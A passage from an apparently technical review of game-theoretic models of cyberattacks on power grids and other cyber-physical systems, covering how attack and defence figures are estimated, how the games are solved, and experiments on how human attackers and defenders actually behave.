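Checking a shortlist is much more practical. At three seconds a run, 50 attacks with 100 runs each would take about four hours, plus the network simulator's running time. However, the co-simulation would test only the shortlisted attacks. A shortlist from the standard steady-state model could easily omit the most damaging attack, since in 22% of the normal-demand cases that model's worst attack shared no lines with the worst attack under the overload rule.

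## Whether the cyber side can be given numbers and the game solved

Engineers can calculate how much power a grid loses when a given line fails. They have no comparable equations for how long an intruder takes to reach that line's controls, or how soon someone notices the intrusion. A game that covers attack, damage and recovery needs all of these figures. Each extra device or stage also multiplies the number of cases, so a modeller who has all the figures may still be unable to solve the game.

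### Where the cyber figures come from

A full-trajectory game needs eight kinds of input on the cyber side. Modellers have taken them from measurements, expert judgement, vulnerability scores and assumptions.

- The map of the network and its devices can come from an existing system. Clark and Zonouz based their 59 computers and firewalls on a real control network. But an accurate map of data flows is sometimes impossible to draw for a cyber-physical system, as Huang, Poskitt and Shar (2024), in *Security Modelling for Cyber-Physical Systems*, point out.
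- Attack paths follow from the map and a judgement about which devices an intruder could enter. Clark and Zonouz assumed that every computer was vulnerable.
- Probabilities of success come from vulnerability scores, formulas or assumption, like the rates of 0.1 and 0.95 for the defended and undefended generator. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) describes an approach that relies on judgement, with each company estimating how likely attacks are and how well countermeasures work.
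- Times to compromise come from formulas that combine the difficulty of an attack with the attacker's skill.
- Detection delays can come from records of past breaches. Error rates are often assumptions, and Imrell and colleagues assumed that their robot's detector made no errors.
- Repair times are mostly round figures that the modeller chooses, such as 72 hours for a power line in the model by Salmeron and colleagues.
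- Costs of actions are usually assumptions too. Karangelos and Wehenkel (2025), in *Electric power system security*, charge the defender 5.55 monetary units for each firewall update.
- Payoffs have the firmest basis, because a physical model supplies most of the calculation. Qin, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Assessment and Defense Resource Allocation of Cyber-physical Distribution Systems*, multiply the load lost by the length of the outage. The length still depends on a repair time, and converting energy into money requires a price, which Karangelos and Wehenkel set at 5,000 units per MWh.

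### Scores, formulas and breach records

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is an industry standard for rating the severity of known software weaknesses. *Composite Metrics for Network Security Analysis* (2020) lists it among the security metrics with probability values, alongside the chances of exploiting a weakness, detecting an attack and compromising a computer. *A Predictive Framework for Cyber Security Analytics using Attack Graphs* (2015) turns scores into probabilities by dividing the exploitability score of each possible next step by the total for all such steps.

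If an attacker can choose between two steps with scores of 8 and 2, the steps have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Scores of 4 and 1 would give the same probabilities, although both steps would be harder. If there is only one step, its probability is 1, however hard it is. The method therefore estimates which step an attacker will take, but a game also needs the chance that the attacker succeeds.

*Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* (2016) also assumes, like much related work, that the probability of exploiting a weakness is the same for every attacker, stays nearly constant over time, and doesn't depend on success elsewhere. It notes that probabilities are hard to estimate for undiscovered weaknesses and for attacks that work by deceiving staff. Software scores would also have been of little use for assessing the intruders in Ukraine if the intruders had valid login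 credentials, as the companies believed.

Assuming that attacks succeed or fail independently can understate the chance that several succeed together. Suppose an attack on each of two substations has a 30% chance of success. Both attacks succeed 9% of the time if they are independent, but 30% of the time if the substations run the same software and a single flaw gives access to both.

Qin and colleagues use formulas instead of scores. The chance of successfully attacking a component is

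p = hs/(f + hs)

where s is what the attacker spends on it, h is how efficiently that spending works, and f is a cost coefficient. The formula has a sensible shape, since each further unit of spending adds less. But with h = 1 and s = 1, the chance is 0.50 if f = 1 and 0.33 if f = 2, and the modeller has to find f and h for every component. A similar formula, with its own coefficients, gives the chance that the component then fails.

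Researchers have modelled times to compromise since at least 2006, when McQueen and colleagues introduced compromise graphs. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) describes how these graphs divide an attack into five kinds of stage: recognition, breaching the perimeter, penetration, gaining higher privileges, and damage. Each link between stages has a random duration, which combines three processes with different probability distributions. According to *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023), the durations depend on how hard the weakness is to exploit and how skilled the attacker is.

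An analyst can then compare the quickest route to the target with and without a defence. If one route takes 20 days and another 35, a firewall that lengthens the first to 50 days delays the attacker by only 15 days, because the attacker will switch to the second. The comparison is only as accurate as the estimated durations. A later method, by Leversage and Byres, estimates an average time to compromise for each level of attacker, but *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* finds that it still needs critical inputs that nobody has a validated way to estimate.

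Breach records provide real measurements, but mostly of what happens after the intruder is inside. *When to Invest in Security?* (2017) used a database of 5,856 publicly disclosed data breaches, with fields for the times to compromise, discovery and containment. Wherever the time to compromise was filled in, it was the same as the incident date, so it added no information. A database of breaches also leaves out failed attempts, which are needed to calculate a success rate. The recorded breaches were also thefts of data, and an intruder who wants to disrupt a physical process may behave differently.

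### What an error in one figure does to the answer

The two-state generator of Zhu and Başar can illustrate how much these figures matter. Suppose that the failure rate under attack with a defence in place is 0.2 instead of the assumed 0.1. Zhu and Başar give no normal-state cost for that rate, but a straight line between the values at 0.1 and 0.95 puts it at about 0.83×10⁴. The value of the game is then

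v(1) = (0.83 + 0.2 × 7.21)/1.2 × 10⁴ ≈ 1.89×10⁴

which is 44% higher than the original 1.31×10⁴. If the rate is 0.05, the value is 0.95×10⁴. Doubling or halving the rate therefore changes the expected loss by a factor of about 1.4.

The decision is less sensitive to the rate than the loss is. Without a defence the loss is 4.35×10⁴, so defending is better at all three rates. If the defence had a price, it would be worth buying for up to 3.04×10⁴ at a rate of 0.1 and up to 2.46×10⁴ at a rate of 0.2. The error would change the decision only if the price were between these two figures.

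### What reviews of the field found

In their review of security modelling, Huang and colleagues searched four databases in August 2024 and selected 15 articles. Their abstract reports 428 search results, but their text reports 366. They list the methods used in 11 of the articles, four of which rely on STRIDE, a Microsoft threat model that is more common in software development. Most methods in the literature assumed simple attacks. Huang and colleagues name two exceptions, one that combines weaknesses in different parts of a distributed system and another that covers several layers of an energy system.

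They also describe a six-month intrusion, adapted from one author's professional experience, that shows what a simple scenario omits. Two adversaries worked together, one on access and the other on malicious software for an isolated control network. They reached that network through an engineer's USB stick. The adversaries first collected information about the plant, then returned to prepare the final attack. A game with a single transition rate could match the six-month wait, but it would give the defender no chance to interrupt the attack halfway.

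The review is only indirect evidence about games. It searched titles for phrases such as "threat model" and "attack model", which would miss most of the games described so far, and none of those games is among its 15 articles.

Many security games also make the simplifying assumption that each player chooses once, without seeing the other's choice first. Qin and colleagues argue that these static games understate the risk to a grid, because defences take years to build and an attacker can study them before choosing a target.

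In *Resilience analysis of cyber-physical systems*, Cassottana, Roomi and colleagues (2023) reviewed quantitative methods for assessing a system before and after a disruption. They arranged the methods into three steps: describing the system, identifying the disruption, and selecting a resilience strategy. They illustrated the procedure on a power substation and its communication network. In a game, identifying the disruption would depend on the strategy selected, since an attacker who can see the strategy chooses the disruption to suit it.

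### How quickly the number of cases grows

If an attacker tries to disable N items and each attempt can succeed or fail, there are 2ᴺ possible outcomes, or 1,024 for ten items. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) calculates expected damage by averaging over the possible combinations of successful steps, assuming that each step succeeds or fails independently.

The number of system states grows in the same way. Ten substations that can each be normal, compromised or degraded have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint states, and 20 substations have about 3.5 billion. Ordinary value iteration has to solve a small game for each joint state in every round.

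Three-level problems are hard to solve even without chance. *A Defender-Attacker-Defender Model for Optimizing the Resilience of Hospital Networks to Cyberattacks* (2026) notes that they are generally NP-hard, even when their structure is fairly simple. Even finding one player's best reply can be hard. In *Power Grid Defense Against Malicious Cascading Failure* (2014), finding the attacker's best reply is NP-complete if the defender randomises and the attacker can strike more than one node, so no known method is fast on every large grid. The defender's best reply is easy to find if the attacker always makes the same attack and the defender can protect as many nodes as the attack includes, because the defender then protects those nodes.

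### Finding the worst attacks without listing them all

Column-and-constraint generation, which dates from 2013, is a standard exact method for three-level problems. Like the method of Brown and colleagues, it builds up a list of attacks and plans against them. The two methods differ in what they add to the planning problem for each attack. Brown and colleagues add an estimate, based on prices, of what protection would save. Column-and-constraint generation adds a complete copy of the operator's decisions (the columns) and of the physical limits on them (the constraints). With k attacks on the list, the planner solves

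min over w, y¹, …, yᵏ of η
subject to η ≥ cyⁱ and yⁱ ∈ Y(w, xⁱ) for i = 1, …, k

where w is the protection plan, xⁱ is the i-th attack, yⁱ is the operator's response to it, and η is the cost after the worst listed attack.

For the town with two power lines, the price-based estimate gave a lower limit of −$572 on the hourly cost when only the attack on line 1 was listed. A full copy of the operator's problem instead gives the exact cost with line 1 protected, $10. Cutting line 2 does not raise that cost, so the search ends.

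*A Defender-Attacker-Defender Model for Optimizing the Resilience of Hospital Networks to Cyberattacks* reports that the method always finishes and is faster than the older approach. The maximum number of rounds is proportional to the number of extreme points of the attacker's set of choices, which can be enormous, but in practice the search often takes far fewer rounds.

Karangelos and Wehenkel applied the method to a grid with 118 substations. The attacker can enter two substations and disconnect the equipment there. The planner can update three firewalls and buy reserve generating capacity. The attacker may be basic or advanced. An updated firewall always stops a basic attacker and never stops an advanced one.

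In the first round, no substations are protected, and both attackers strike substations 69 and 80. The planner protects those two, and the basic attacker moves to 10 and 26. By the fourth round, the basic attacker's list contains three pairs of substations. Protecting every substation in them would take five firewalls. The planner has only three, so it protects one substation in each pair. The search ends after 14 rounds, although there are 6,903 possible pairs.

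Those 14 rounds took 55 minutes on a laptop, with more than 99% of the time spent finding the worst attacks. The same problem on a 24-substation grid took 11 seconds, so a grid five times as large took about 300 times as long. Solving the game also takes longer when the attacker can enter more substations. On the smaller grid, raising that number from two to six increased the number of rounds from 11 to 30 and made each round longer, so the total time rose from about 11 seconds to more than two minutes.

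*Vulnerability-Based Optimal Grid Defense Strategies for Enhancing Cyber-Physical Energy System Resilience* (2025) points out that a modeller must rerun a three-level model whenever demand or either player's budget changes. At 55 minutes a run, covering every combination of 24 hourly demand levels and five budgets would take four and a half days. A defence problem with only one level is much quicker to solve. *Preventive-Corrective Cyber-Defense* (2023) solves a linear one in 1 to 11 seconds on grids with 14 to 300 junctions.

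### When protection and attacks can fail

Most three-level models avoid the 2ᴺ outcomes by assuming that protection always works and that attacks on unprotected components always succeed. Affar and Medal (2024) show how these assumptions can give poor results in *A Successive Refinement Algorithm for Tri-Level Stochastic Defender-Attacker Problems*. In their example, each player divides six units of resources among the links of a small network. A model that assumes perfect protection puts two units on each of three links and predicts that a flow of 30 will survive the attack.

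If a link with d units of defence and a units of attack instead survives with probability d/(d + a), the attacker spreads its resources more widely, and the expected flow under the same plan drops to 10. The best plan under this rule protects five links and keeps the expected flow at 19.7.

Their solution method groups outcomes instead of listing them all, and splits a group only if its average is misleading. Suppose power reaches a town through two lines in a row, each with a capacity of 10 MW and a 50% chance of surviving. Replacing each line by its average capacity of 5 MW suggests that 5 MW will get through, but the true average is 2.5 MW because both lines must survive. Splitting on whether the first line survives corrects the error. If it fails, nothing gets through, and if it survives, the second line delivers 5 MW on average. These two groups give the exact answer without listing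 all four outcomes.

On an 81-node network with small budgets, this method took 18.5 seconds, while using a full list took 1,239 seconds. Increasing the budgets made the problems harder to solve than increasing the network size did. With four units for each player, going from 9 nodes to 81 raised the time from 3 to 19 seconds. With 16 units each, the method solved only two of five test problems on the 9-node network within half an hour, and none on the larger networks, even with longer time limits.

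### Smaller states, shorter horizons and learned strategies

Aggregation replaces many states with a few that matter for the decision. Twenty identical devices, each normal or compromised, have more than a million joint states, but only 21 if the modeller records just the number compromised. But the count does not show which devices are compromised, and on a grid with unequal substations that can determine the damage.

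Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical low-rank equilibrium computation for stochastic games*, use a computer to find a suitable summary. They estimate that with 1,000 to 10,000 physical variables, one update in ordinary value iteration with a neural network takes a billion to a trillion operations. Their shortcut relies on the players' limited influence:

xₜ₊₁ = f₀(xₜ) + Bₐ(xₜ)a + B_d(xₜ)d + wₜ

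Here x is the physical state, f₀ describes how it changes when neither player acts, a and d are the players' actions, and w is noise. In the power-grid tests, the attacker has three channels and the defender five, so at any moment together they can change thousands of voltages in only eight directions. The neural network that estimates future payoffs can therefore compress the voltages into a few numbers before estimating them.

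With 2,000 voltages, the method needed about a twelfth as many operations as the full-size neural network and ran about four times as fast, but with 100 voltages it needed more operations. Compressing 1,000 voltages to five numbers reduced the defender's payoff by 2.3% compared with the full-size network, which is the baseline because nobody has an exact solution. The state contains only voltages, so the model doesn't include cleaning up compromised computers after an attack.

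Moving-horizon methods, like Miao and colleagues', reduce the number of future steps considered instead. Zhu presents these methods, together with several kinds of learning, as tools for cyber resilience when threats change and the players have incomplete knowledge. A defender who plans again at every step can use new figures as soon as they arrive, but may miss benefits that come later. If a repair means losing 5 service hours now but prevents a loss of 12 three steps later, a defender who looks only one step ahead will not make it.

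In reinforcement learning, a program improves its strategy by trial and error in a simulator. It needs no table of transition probabilities, although the simulator still contains assumptions about how often attacks succeed. Mazaheri Khamaneh, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks*, generate many operating states of a grid, find the worst attack on each, and train a program to respond. Not counting training time, the program chooses a response in 0.21 milliseconds, while a new three-level calculation takes minutes or hours.

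Multi-agent reinforcement learning divides the defence among several programs. *Hierarchical Adversarially-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2025) tests teams of 4, 8, 12 and 24 local defenders. Each defender can do nothing, raise an alert, isolate its subsystem or install a patch. A team of 24 has 4²⁴ (about 280 trillion) joint actions, but each defender chooses among only four. A coordinator receives a 32-number summary of the whole system, which is another form of aggregation.

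The methods differ in what they guarantee about the strategies they produce.

| Method | What it guarantees |
|---|---|
| Value iteration on a complete table | Approaches the exact value of a finite, discounted zero-sum game |
| Column-and-constraint generation | The best protection plan within a chosen tolerance, if every attack problem is solved exactly |
| Successive refinement | The same when protection and attacks can fail, if it finishes |
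| Moving horizon | A solution to each short game, but not in general to the whole game |
| Low-rank approximation (Tian and colleagues) | A result near the equilibrium, with a very loose limit on the error |
| Reinforcement learning with neural networks | In general, no equilibrium |

In the three-level models, the defender's best plan and the attacker's best reply form a Stackelberg equilibrium. Tian and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error, but it is more than a thousand times the error they measured, so it gives little information about accuracy in practice.

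A proof that an equilibrium exists doesn't mean that a learning program will find it. One partial test is to fix the trained defender's strategy and train a new attacker against it. If the defender loses 20 service hours against the attacker it trained with and 35 against the new one, its strategy is weaker than the first result suggested. A still better attacker might cause more damage, so doing well on this test doesn't prove that the strategy is good.

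### Choosing a defence without exact figures

Modellers can often replace an uncertain figure with a range. For the generator, failure rates from 0.05 to 0.2 gave losses from 0.95×10⁴ to 1.89×10⁴, and the decision was the same throughout. The range still needs some evidence, but less than an exact figure does.

Worst-case analysis uses only the most harmful end of each range. This gives a safe upper limit on the loss, but that combination of values may be very unlikely. If ten independent figures each have a 10% chance of being that bad, there is a one in ten billion chance that they all are.

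Planning only for the strongest attacker can also mean leaving out cheap protection that works against weaker ones. On the 24-substation grid of Karangelos and Wehenkel, a planner who expects only the advanced attacker updates no firewalls, because they would not help. The planner spends an extra 17% of normal operating cost on generation and reserves, and expected damage adds another 83%. If the attacker is equally likely to be basic or advanced, the best plan updates 21 firewalls and costs 157% of normal in total. The plan for the advanced attacker would cost 201% in that case, because every substation would be open to a basic attacker.

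This model has the structure of a Bayesian game, in which a player assigns a probability to each type the other player could be. It also assumes that an attacker who can bypass one firewall can bypass them all. If the firewalls share a flaw, this is more realistic than treating them as independent, and it leaves two cases to consider instead of 2ᴺ.

The best plan still depends on which types of attacker are assumed. On the 118-substation grid, the planner protects substations 26, 59 and 80 if the attacker is certain to be basic, but replaces 80 with 69 if the attacker could be basic or advanced. The choice changes because the planner picks different physical measures when an advanced attacker is possible. Those measures also help against the basic attacker, which changes where firewalls are most useful.

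A defender can update such probabilities during an attack. Suppose the two types are equally likely at first, and an advanced attacker gets past a given defence 40% of the time and a basic one 5%. After a breach, the probability that the attacker is advanced rises to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.05) = 89%. Algikar, Fenu and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants*, combine this kind of Bayesian updating with a Stackelberg game and reinforcement learning. They tested their method on local grids with 13 and 123 junctions, which contain small generators and other distributed equipment. It does not need a map of the grid, which removes one input from the list. They also prove a bound that links the defender's payoff to its uncertainty about the attacker. But Bayesian updating still needs data to estimate figures such as the 40% and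 5% here.

Sensitivity analysis shows which figures are worth measuring. In the three-state grid from the section on stochastic games, prevention must cut intrusions by at least 46% to give a lower future loss from the normal state than doubling the speed of repair. The earlier comparison assumed a cut of 50%. To tell these two cuts apart, an operator would have to distinguish a daily intrusion probability of 0.108 from one of 0.100. Measuring a probability of that size with a standard error of 0.004 takes about 5,600 daily attempts, which is 15 years of data.

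The operator may not need that much precision. If prevention turned out to cut intrusions by only 40%, the future loss would be 16.7 hours, and choosing prevention over faster repair would have lost an extra 1.3 service hours.

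## Whether attackers and defenders behave as the games assume

Even when its figures are exact, a game predicts an attack correctly only if the attacker chooses as the model assumes. Most of the games described so far assume an attacker who knows the system, wants to do as much damage as possible and works out the best way to do it. Real attackers may know only part of the system, have other motives and have little time. The people who defend grids and vehicles also make mistakes.

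### The case for assuming the worst

Brown and colleagues give a practical reason and a logical one for planning against a fully informed attacker. The practical one is that information is easy to get. They quote a captured al-Qaeda training manual's estimate that at least 80% of information about an enemy is available from open sources. In their own exercises, public sources often held everything needed to plan a devastating attack.

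The logical reason, given in the first section, is that a less capable attacker can do no more damage than the plan allows for. This holds whether the attacker falls short through ignorance, haste or an interest in something other than damage. The argument requires no knowledge of the attacker, but it does require a set of possible attacks, X, and the loss each one causes, L. Abdallah, Woods and colleagues (2020) use the same argument in *BASCPS*. They study mistakes by defenders but assume a fully rational attacker, because one who misjudges probabilities may miss the weakest route.

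The bound depends on how well L and X are specified. If the physical model leaves out the automatic disconnection of overloaded lines, as in the comparison by Chio and colleagues, even a clumsy attacker can exceed the computed worst-case loss. L must also include everything the defender cares about. If it counts only undelivered power, the bound doesn't limit how long operators must work without remote control. X must contain the attack that actually happens, so a model that allows only for broken lines gives no guarantee against a hijacked controller. Brown and colleagues accept that a defender may be guessing the attacker's resources, and advise solving the model for a range of them.

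A plan with the lowest worst-case loss can also be poor value against likelier attackers, as Karangelos and Wehenkel's firewall example showed. Its value depends on the mix of attackers. The table shows invented losses, in service hours, for two plans that cost the same.

| | Expert attacker | Ordinary attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 40 | 30 |
| Plan B | 60 | 5 |

Worst-case analysis selects plan A. If one attacker in ten is an expert, plan A loses 31 hours on average and plan B only 10.5. Plan A has the lower average only if more than 56% of attackers are experts. But choosing plan B requires an estimate of that share, which worst-case analysis is meant to avoid. Brown and colleagues argue that civilian planners should prepare for what is possible instead of what somebody judges likely. Their advice is sound when nobody has good evidence about the attackers, but ignoring such evidence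 when it exists can lead to greater losses.

### Players who think a few steps ahead

Level-k models replace perfect foresight with a fixed number of reasoning steps. A level-0 player follows a simple rule, such as choosing at random. A level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on.

In the two-substation game of the first section, customers lose 0.5 hours if the operator protects the substation under attack and 4 hours if it protects the other one. Suppose a level-0 attacker always strikes north because that substation is easier to find. A level-1 operator protects north, and customers lose 0.5 hours. A level-2 attacker expects this and strikes south, so a level-3 operator protects south. But if the attacker is actually level-0, the level-3 operator's customers lose 4 hours, so extra reasoning is harmful when the operator overestimates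 how far the attacker reasons.

Cognitive-hierarchy models soften this by letting a player expect a mixture of opponents from all the lower levels. If the operator believes that 70% of attackers strike north and 30% south, protecting north leads to an average loss of 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.55 hours, which is better than splitting the budget. If the operator believes that fewer than 57% strike north, splitting is better.

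*On Bounded Rationality in Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (Sanjab and Saad, 2016) applies the idea to wide-area protection, the problem Guo and colleagues studied, and also uses a grid with five junctions and six lines. The attacker targets one line by compromising the two cyber nodes that most influence it, and the defender secures the nodes for one line. Restoring a disconnected line takes 12 hours and costs $80,000, and the grid costs more to run in the meantime.

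The attacker is one of three types. A level 0 attacker picks a line at random. A level 1 attacker can observe power flows but cannot calculate their economic effect, so it attacks the line carrying the most power, line 1. A level 2 attacker can do the full calculation and attacks the line whose loss costs the most, line 3. The table compares three defences, using the published payoffs. Some loss remains even when the defender guesses correctly, because other nodes can fail by themselves.

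| Defence | Loss against level 0 | Against level 1 | Against level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saddle-point mixture | $110,200 | $110,200 | $110,200 |
| Always line 1 | $110,000 | $38,800 | $142,300 |
| Always line 3 | $109,300 | $139,500 | $38,600 |

The saddle-point defence protects against the worst case by keeping the defender's loss the same against every attacker. A defender with good information about the attacker can do much better. Sanjab and Saad let each attacker level be τ times as common as the one below it, and choose the better of the two fixed defences for each τ. They report that this improves the defender's payoff by 78% at τ = 0.5, 67% at τ = 1 and 55% at τ = 5, and conclude that the gain shrinks as attackers become more capable.

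The paper's own payoffs contradict those percentages. They give reductions in expected loss of about 14%, 13% and 48%, which reverses the trend. The level-2 attacker understands the grid perfectly but assumes that the defender is equally likely to protect any line, so it always attacks line 3 and is easy to stop. If it began to anticipate the defence, it would switch to line 2 and cause a loss of $141,000, 28% more than the saddle-point defence allows. Ranking attackers on a single scale of "levels" can therefore confuse knowledge of the grid with the ability to predict the defender.

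### An operator who suspects an intruder

Backhaus, Bent and colleagues (2013), in *Cyber-Physical Security*, use level-k reasoning to model an operator who does not know whether there is an attacker. Their circuit connects a substation, a group of customers and a generator. Each minute, the operator can raise or lower the substation's voltage by one step. The attacker, if there is one, controls the generator's reactive power, the part of its output that raises or lowers voltage. The customers' voltage should stay within 5% of normal.

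The level-0 intruder shifts the voltage slowly, so that an unsuspecting operator compensates until the equipment is near its limit. The intruder then suddenly reverses direction. The operator needs several minutes to step the equipment back, and the voltage stays out of range until then.

Backhaus and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one level-1 operator on a circuit with no intruder and another on a circuit where an intruder was present in half the runs. In a test with no intruder for the first 50 minutes, the two behaved much the same. Once the intruder arrived, the first operator followed the slow drift and the customers' voltage left the permitted range. The second operator held the substation's voltage almost steady. The customers' voltage stayed within the permitted range, and the generator's voltage left it for much shorter periods than under the first operator.

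Suspicion therefore seems to have cost little on this circuit, although Backhaus and colleagues give no separate figure for the cost of suspecting an attack that is absent. In general, it pays to be wary if

p × s > (1 − p) × c

where p is the probability that an intruder is present, s is what wariness saves in that case, and c is what it costs otherwise. If wariness saves 5 service hours on a day with an intruder and wastes 0.1 hours on a day without one, it is worthwhile as long as p is above 2%.

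Operators also performed badly if an intruder was present in fewer than 10% of their training runs, because they had seen too few attacks to learn from. Performance levelled off from 20% upwards, so Backhaus and colleagues trained all their later operators at 20%, even for circuits where they put the chance of an intruder at 1%. For a circuit with that 1% chance and an operator trained this way, they estimated that each megawatt of generator capacity caused $108 of voltage problems an hour and supplied $80 of energy an hour. The estimate assumes one sensitive customer and a cost of $300 per incident. The generator would be worth having if each incident cost less than about $222.

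All these results are for an intruder who follows one fixed rule. An intruder who expected a wary operator might behave differently, but the simulations did not include these higher levels of reasoning.

### How people divide a security budget

Experiments can directly test whether defenders behave as the games assume. Abdallah and colleagues asked 145 students to protect a valuable asset in a small network by dividing 24 units of defence among its links. The students did this ten times for each network and learned after each round whether the attack had succeeded. They received $5 for taking part. According to *Morshed* (2020), which describes the same experiment, they could earn another $7.50 per network if their defence held in a randomly chosen round.

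In one network, an attacker could take either of two routes, each with two links, but both routes ended in the same link. The defender's best plan was to put all 24 units on that link, since every unit there protected against both routes. Only 27% of the students did this.

Abdallah and colleagues explain much of the difference by probability weighting, the tendency to treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. They use the formula

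w(p) = exp[−(−ln p)^α]

where p is the true probability, w(p) is the perceived one, and α = 1 means no distortion. At α = 0.6, a 1% chance feels like 8% and a 90% chance feels like 77%. Lowering the risk on a completely undefended link then seems to achieve more than it really does, so a student puts something on every link. The model predicts about 14 units on the final link and 2.5 on each of the other four. An attacker on either route then faces 19 units instead of 24.

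Weighting cannot explain the results on a second network, which had an extra link between the two routes. The best plan puts none of the budget on that link for any value of α, but only 29% of the students left it undefended. Abdallah and colleagues attribute the other students' choice to "spreading", a preference for dividing a budget over all the available options.

By the later rounds, only 32% of the students had improved their choices on the first network, while 27% had got worse and 41% showed no learning. The result of a single round is an unreliable guide to the quality of a plan, because a bad plan can succeed by luck. Students playing for a few dollars are also a poor substitute for plant managers with professional tools, and the experiment did not test whether such managers have the same habits.

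Abdallah and colleagues modeled the effects of such habits on two systems, one with a solar generator and an electric-vehicle charging station, and the other an industrial control system. When the defenders misjudged probabilities, assuming they were rational understated the loss by a factor of up to 3.3 in the first system and 3.6 in the second. With spreading, the factors reached 8.3 and 826. A ratio of 826 is possible only if the rational plan's loss was at most 0.12% of the maximum, so the ratio alone does not show that the actual loss was large.

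The harm from these mistakes also depends on how the system is organised. When the number of links between two defenders' networks rose from 2 to 12, the total loss rose by 500% for rational defenders and by 1,230% for biased ones, who wasted more of their budgets on the extra links. Letting defenders spend money on each other's networks helped both kinds, cutting the total loss by 88.5% for rational defenders and 81.2% for biased ones when one defender held only 20% of the budget. When the budget was split 40:60 or more unevenly, two biased defenders who cooperated did better than two rational ones who did not.

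### Skilled attackers in a test network

There is less evidence about attackers. In GAMBiT, the largest experiment here, researchers asked 61 people who had passed a test of hacking skill to steal data from a simulated business network (Beltz, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*). The network had 38 virtual machines, 13 of which formed the only workable route. Each participant worked for two eight-hour days (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025, *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments*).

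Forty-one of the participants attacked a network in which the researchers had planted "triggers" meant to exploit common errors of judgement. One was a note that offered faster access at a higher risk of detection. Others were accounts whose names falsely suggested administrator rights. The other 20 participants attacked the same network without triggers.

The participants who met triggers got less far into the network (p = 0.0495, just under the usual threshold of 0.05), sent a smaller share of their commands to machines on the workable route (p = 0.003), and set off more alerts. The triggers may not explain the whole difference, because the groups took part at different times, with the control group between the two trigger groups, and the researchers improved the set-up after the first round.

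This is good evidence that a defender can steer skilled people away from their best route. Nobody calculated a game's equilibrium, so it does not show how far these people were from one. The network also controlled no physical process. A damage-maximising model would still give a valid upper limit on the damage from these attackers, but it would leave out the benefit of the triggers, because a perfectly informed attacker would ignore them.

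### Attitudes to risk

Players may understand the probabilities and still disagree about which risks are worth taking. Clavijo Mesa, Wu and Zio (2025), in *Game theory-based defense strategies against coordinated attacks on multi-state interdependent critical infrastructures*, model this with cumulative prospect theory, in which people measure outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain, and overweight unlikely outcomes.

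The modeled system links a 57-node power network to a 39-node water network. Power stations need cooling water and water pumps need electricity, but every supplier has two sources, so a failure spreads only if both stop working normally. The defender divides a budget among up to three critical nodes, and the attacker sees the division before responding.

In the water network, the failure of the most important node alone removes 15% of the combined service, compared with 2% for each of the next two, and both players put between 64% and 78% of their resources into that node. In the power network, the three critical nodes are about equally important and the players divide their resources almost evenly. Protecting three water nodes cuts the attacker's payoff from 0.226 to 0.076, while protecting three power nodes hardly changes the defender's payoff.

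These results probably depend more on the networks than on the players' attitudes to risk. Clavijo Mesa and colleagues took the risk parameters from earlier work by Wu and colleagues, and did not compare the results with those for risk-neutral players. Their choice of reference point also means that the parameter for loss aversion, one of the theory's main effects, makes no difference. The defender's payoff is the share of service that survives, which is never negative, so an operator left with 89% of service counts this as a gain of 89% rather than a loss of 11%.

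### What each side can see

A player can reason perfectly and still choose badly for lack of information. In the circuit of Backhaus and colleagues, the operator can see the voltages but not the output of the compromised generator, while the intruder sees little beyond the generator and its surroundings. When the operator raises the substation's voltage, the voltage at the generator should rise too. If the two repeatedly move in opposite directions, an intruder may be interfering. The operator learns nothing from this test unless it changes the substation's voltage.

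Some models avoid the problem by treating detection as an input. In *HIOA-CPS* (Abdallah, Mitra and colleagues, 2021), several defenders protect connected parts of a system, and each uses alerts from intrusion sensors to judge whether its network is at risk. Each defender spends nothing while there is no alert. Defenders therefore don't respond to an intruder who triggers no sensor, and the model provides no way to calculate the cost of delayed detection.

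Games of incomplete information represent hidden facts as types, like the basic and advanced attackers of Karangelos and Wehenkel. During a recovery, the types could be "intruder still present" and "intruder gone". A player's strategy specifies what each type would do. At equilibrium, each type does the best it can given the player's beliefs, and those beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule, as in the response engine of Zonouz and colleagues.

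The end of a recovery shows why this matters. Suppose that operators have cleaned their computers but there is a 20% chance that an intruder remains. A scan finds a remaining intruder 70% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the scan finds nothing, the chance that an intruder remains is

0.2 × 0.3 ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) = 7%

Suppose also that reconnecting remote control with an intruder inside would cause a second blackout, with 100 service hours lost. Reconnecting now then has an expected loss of 7 service hours. A second, independent scan would catch the intruder in 4.9% of cases, saving 4.9 service hours on average, ignoring the work of cleaning the computers again. The scan is worth doing if the delay loses fewer service hours than that.

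Interpreting the results becomes a game when the intruder knows about the scans and can stay quiet until they are over. If staying quiet cuts the chance of detection from 70% to 20%, a clean scan only lowers the probability of an intruder from 20% to 17%. To interpret the scan, the operator has to estimate what the intruder would do during it, and the intruder's decision depends on how long the operator will wait. A model in which recovery ends at a fixed time that both players know leaves out this interaction.

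Including the operator's uncertainty about the cyber state makes the problem much larger. The model must then represent the operator's situation as a probability for each of a few cyber states instead of as a single state, and the intruder must consider what the operator believes. Backhaus and colleagues keep their game manageable by having each player remember a short summary of past events instead of the whole history.

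### Players that keep learning

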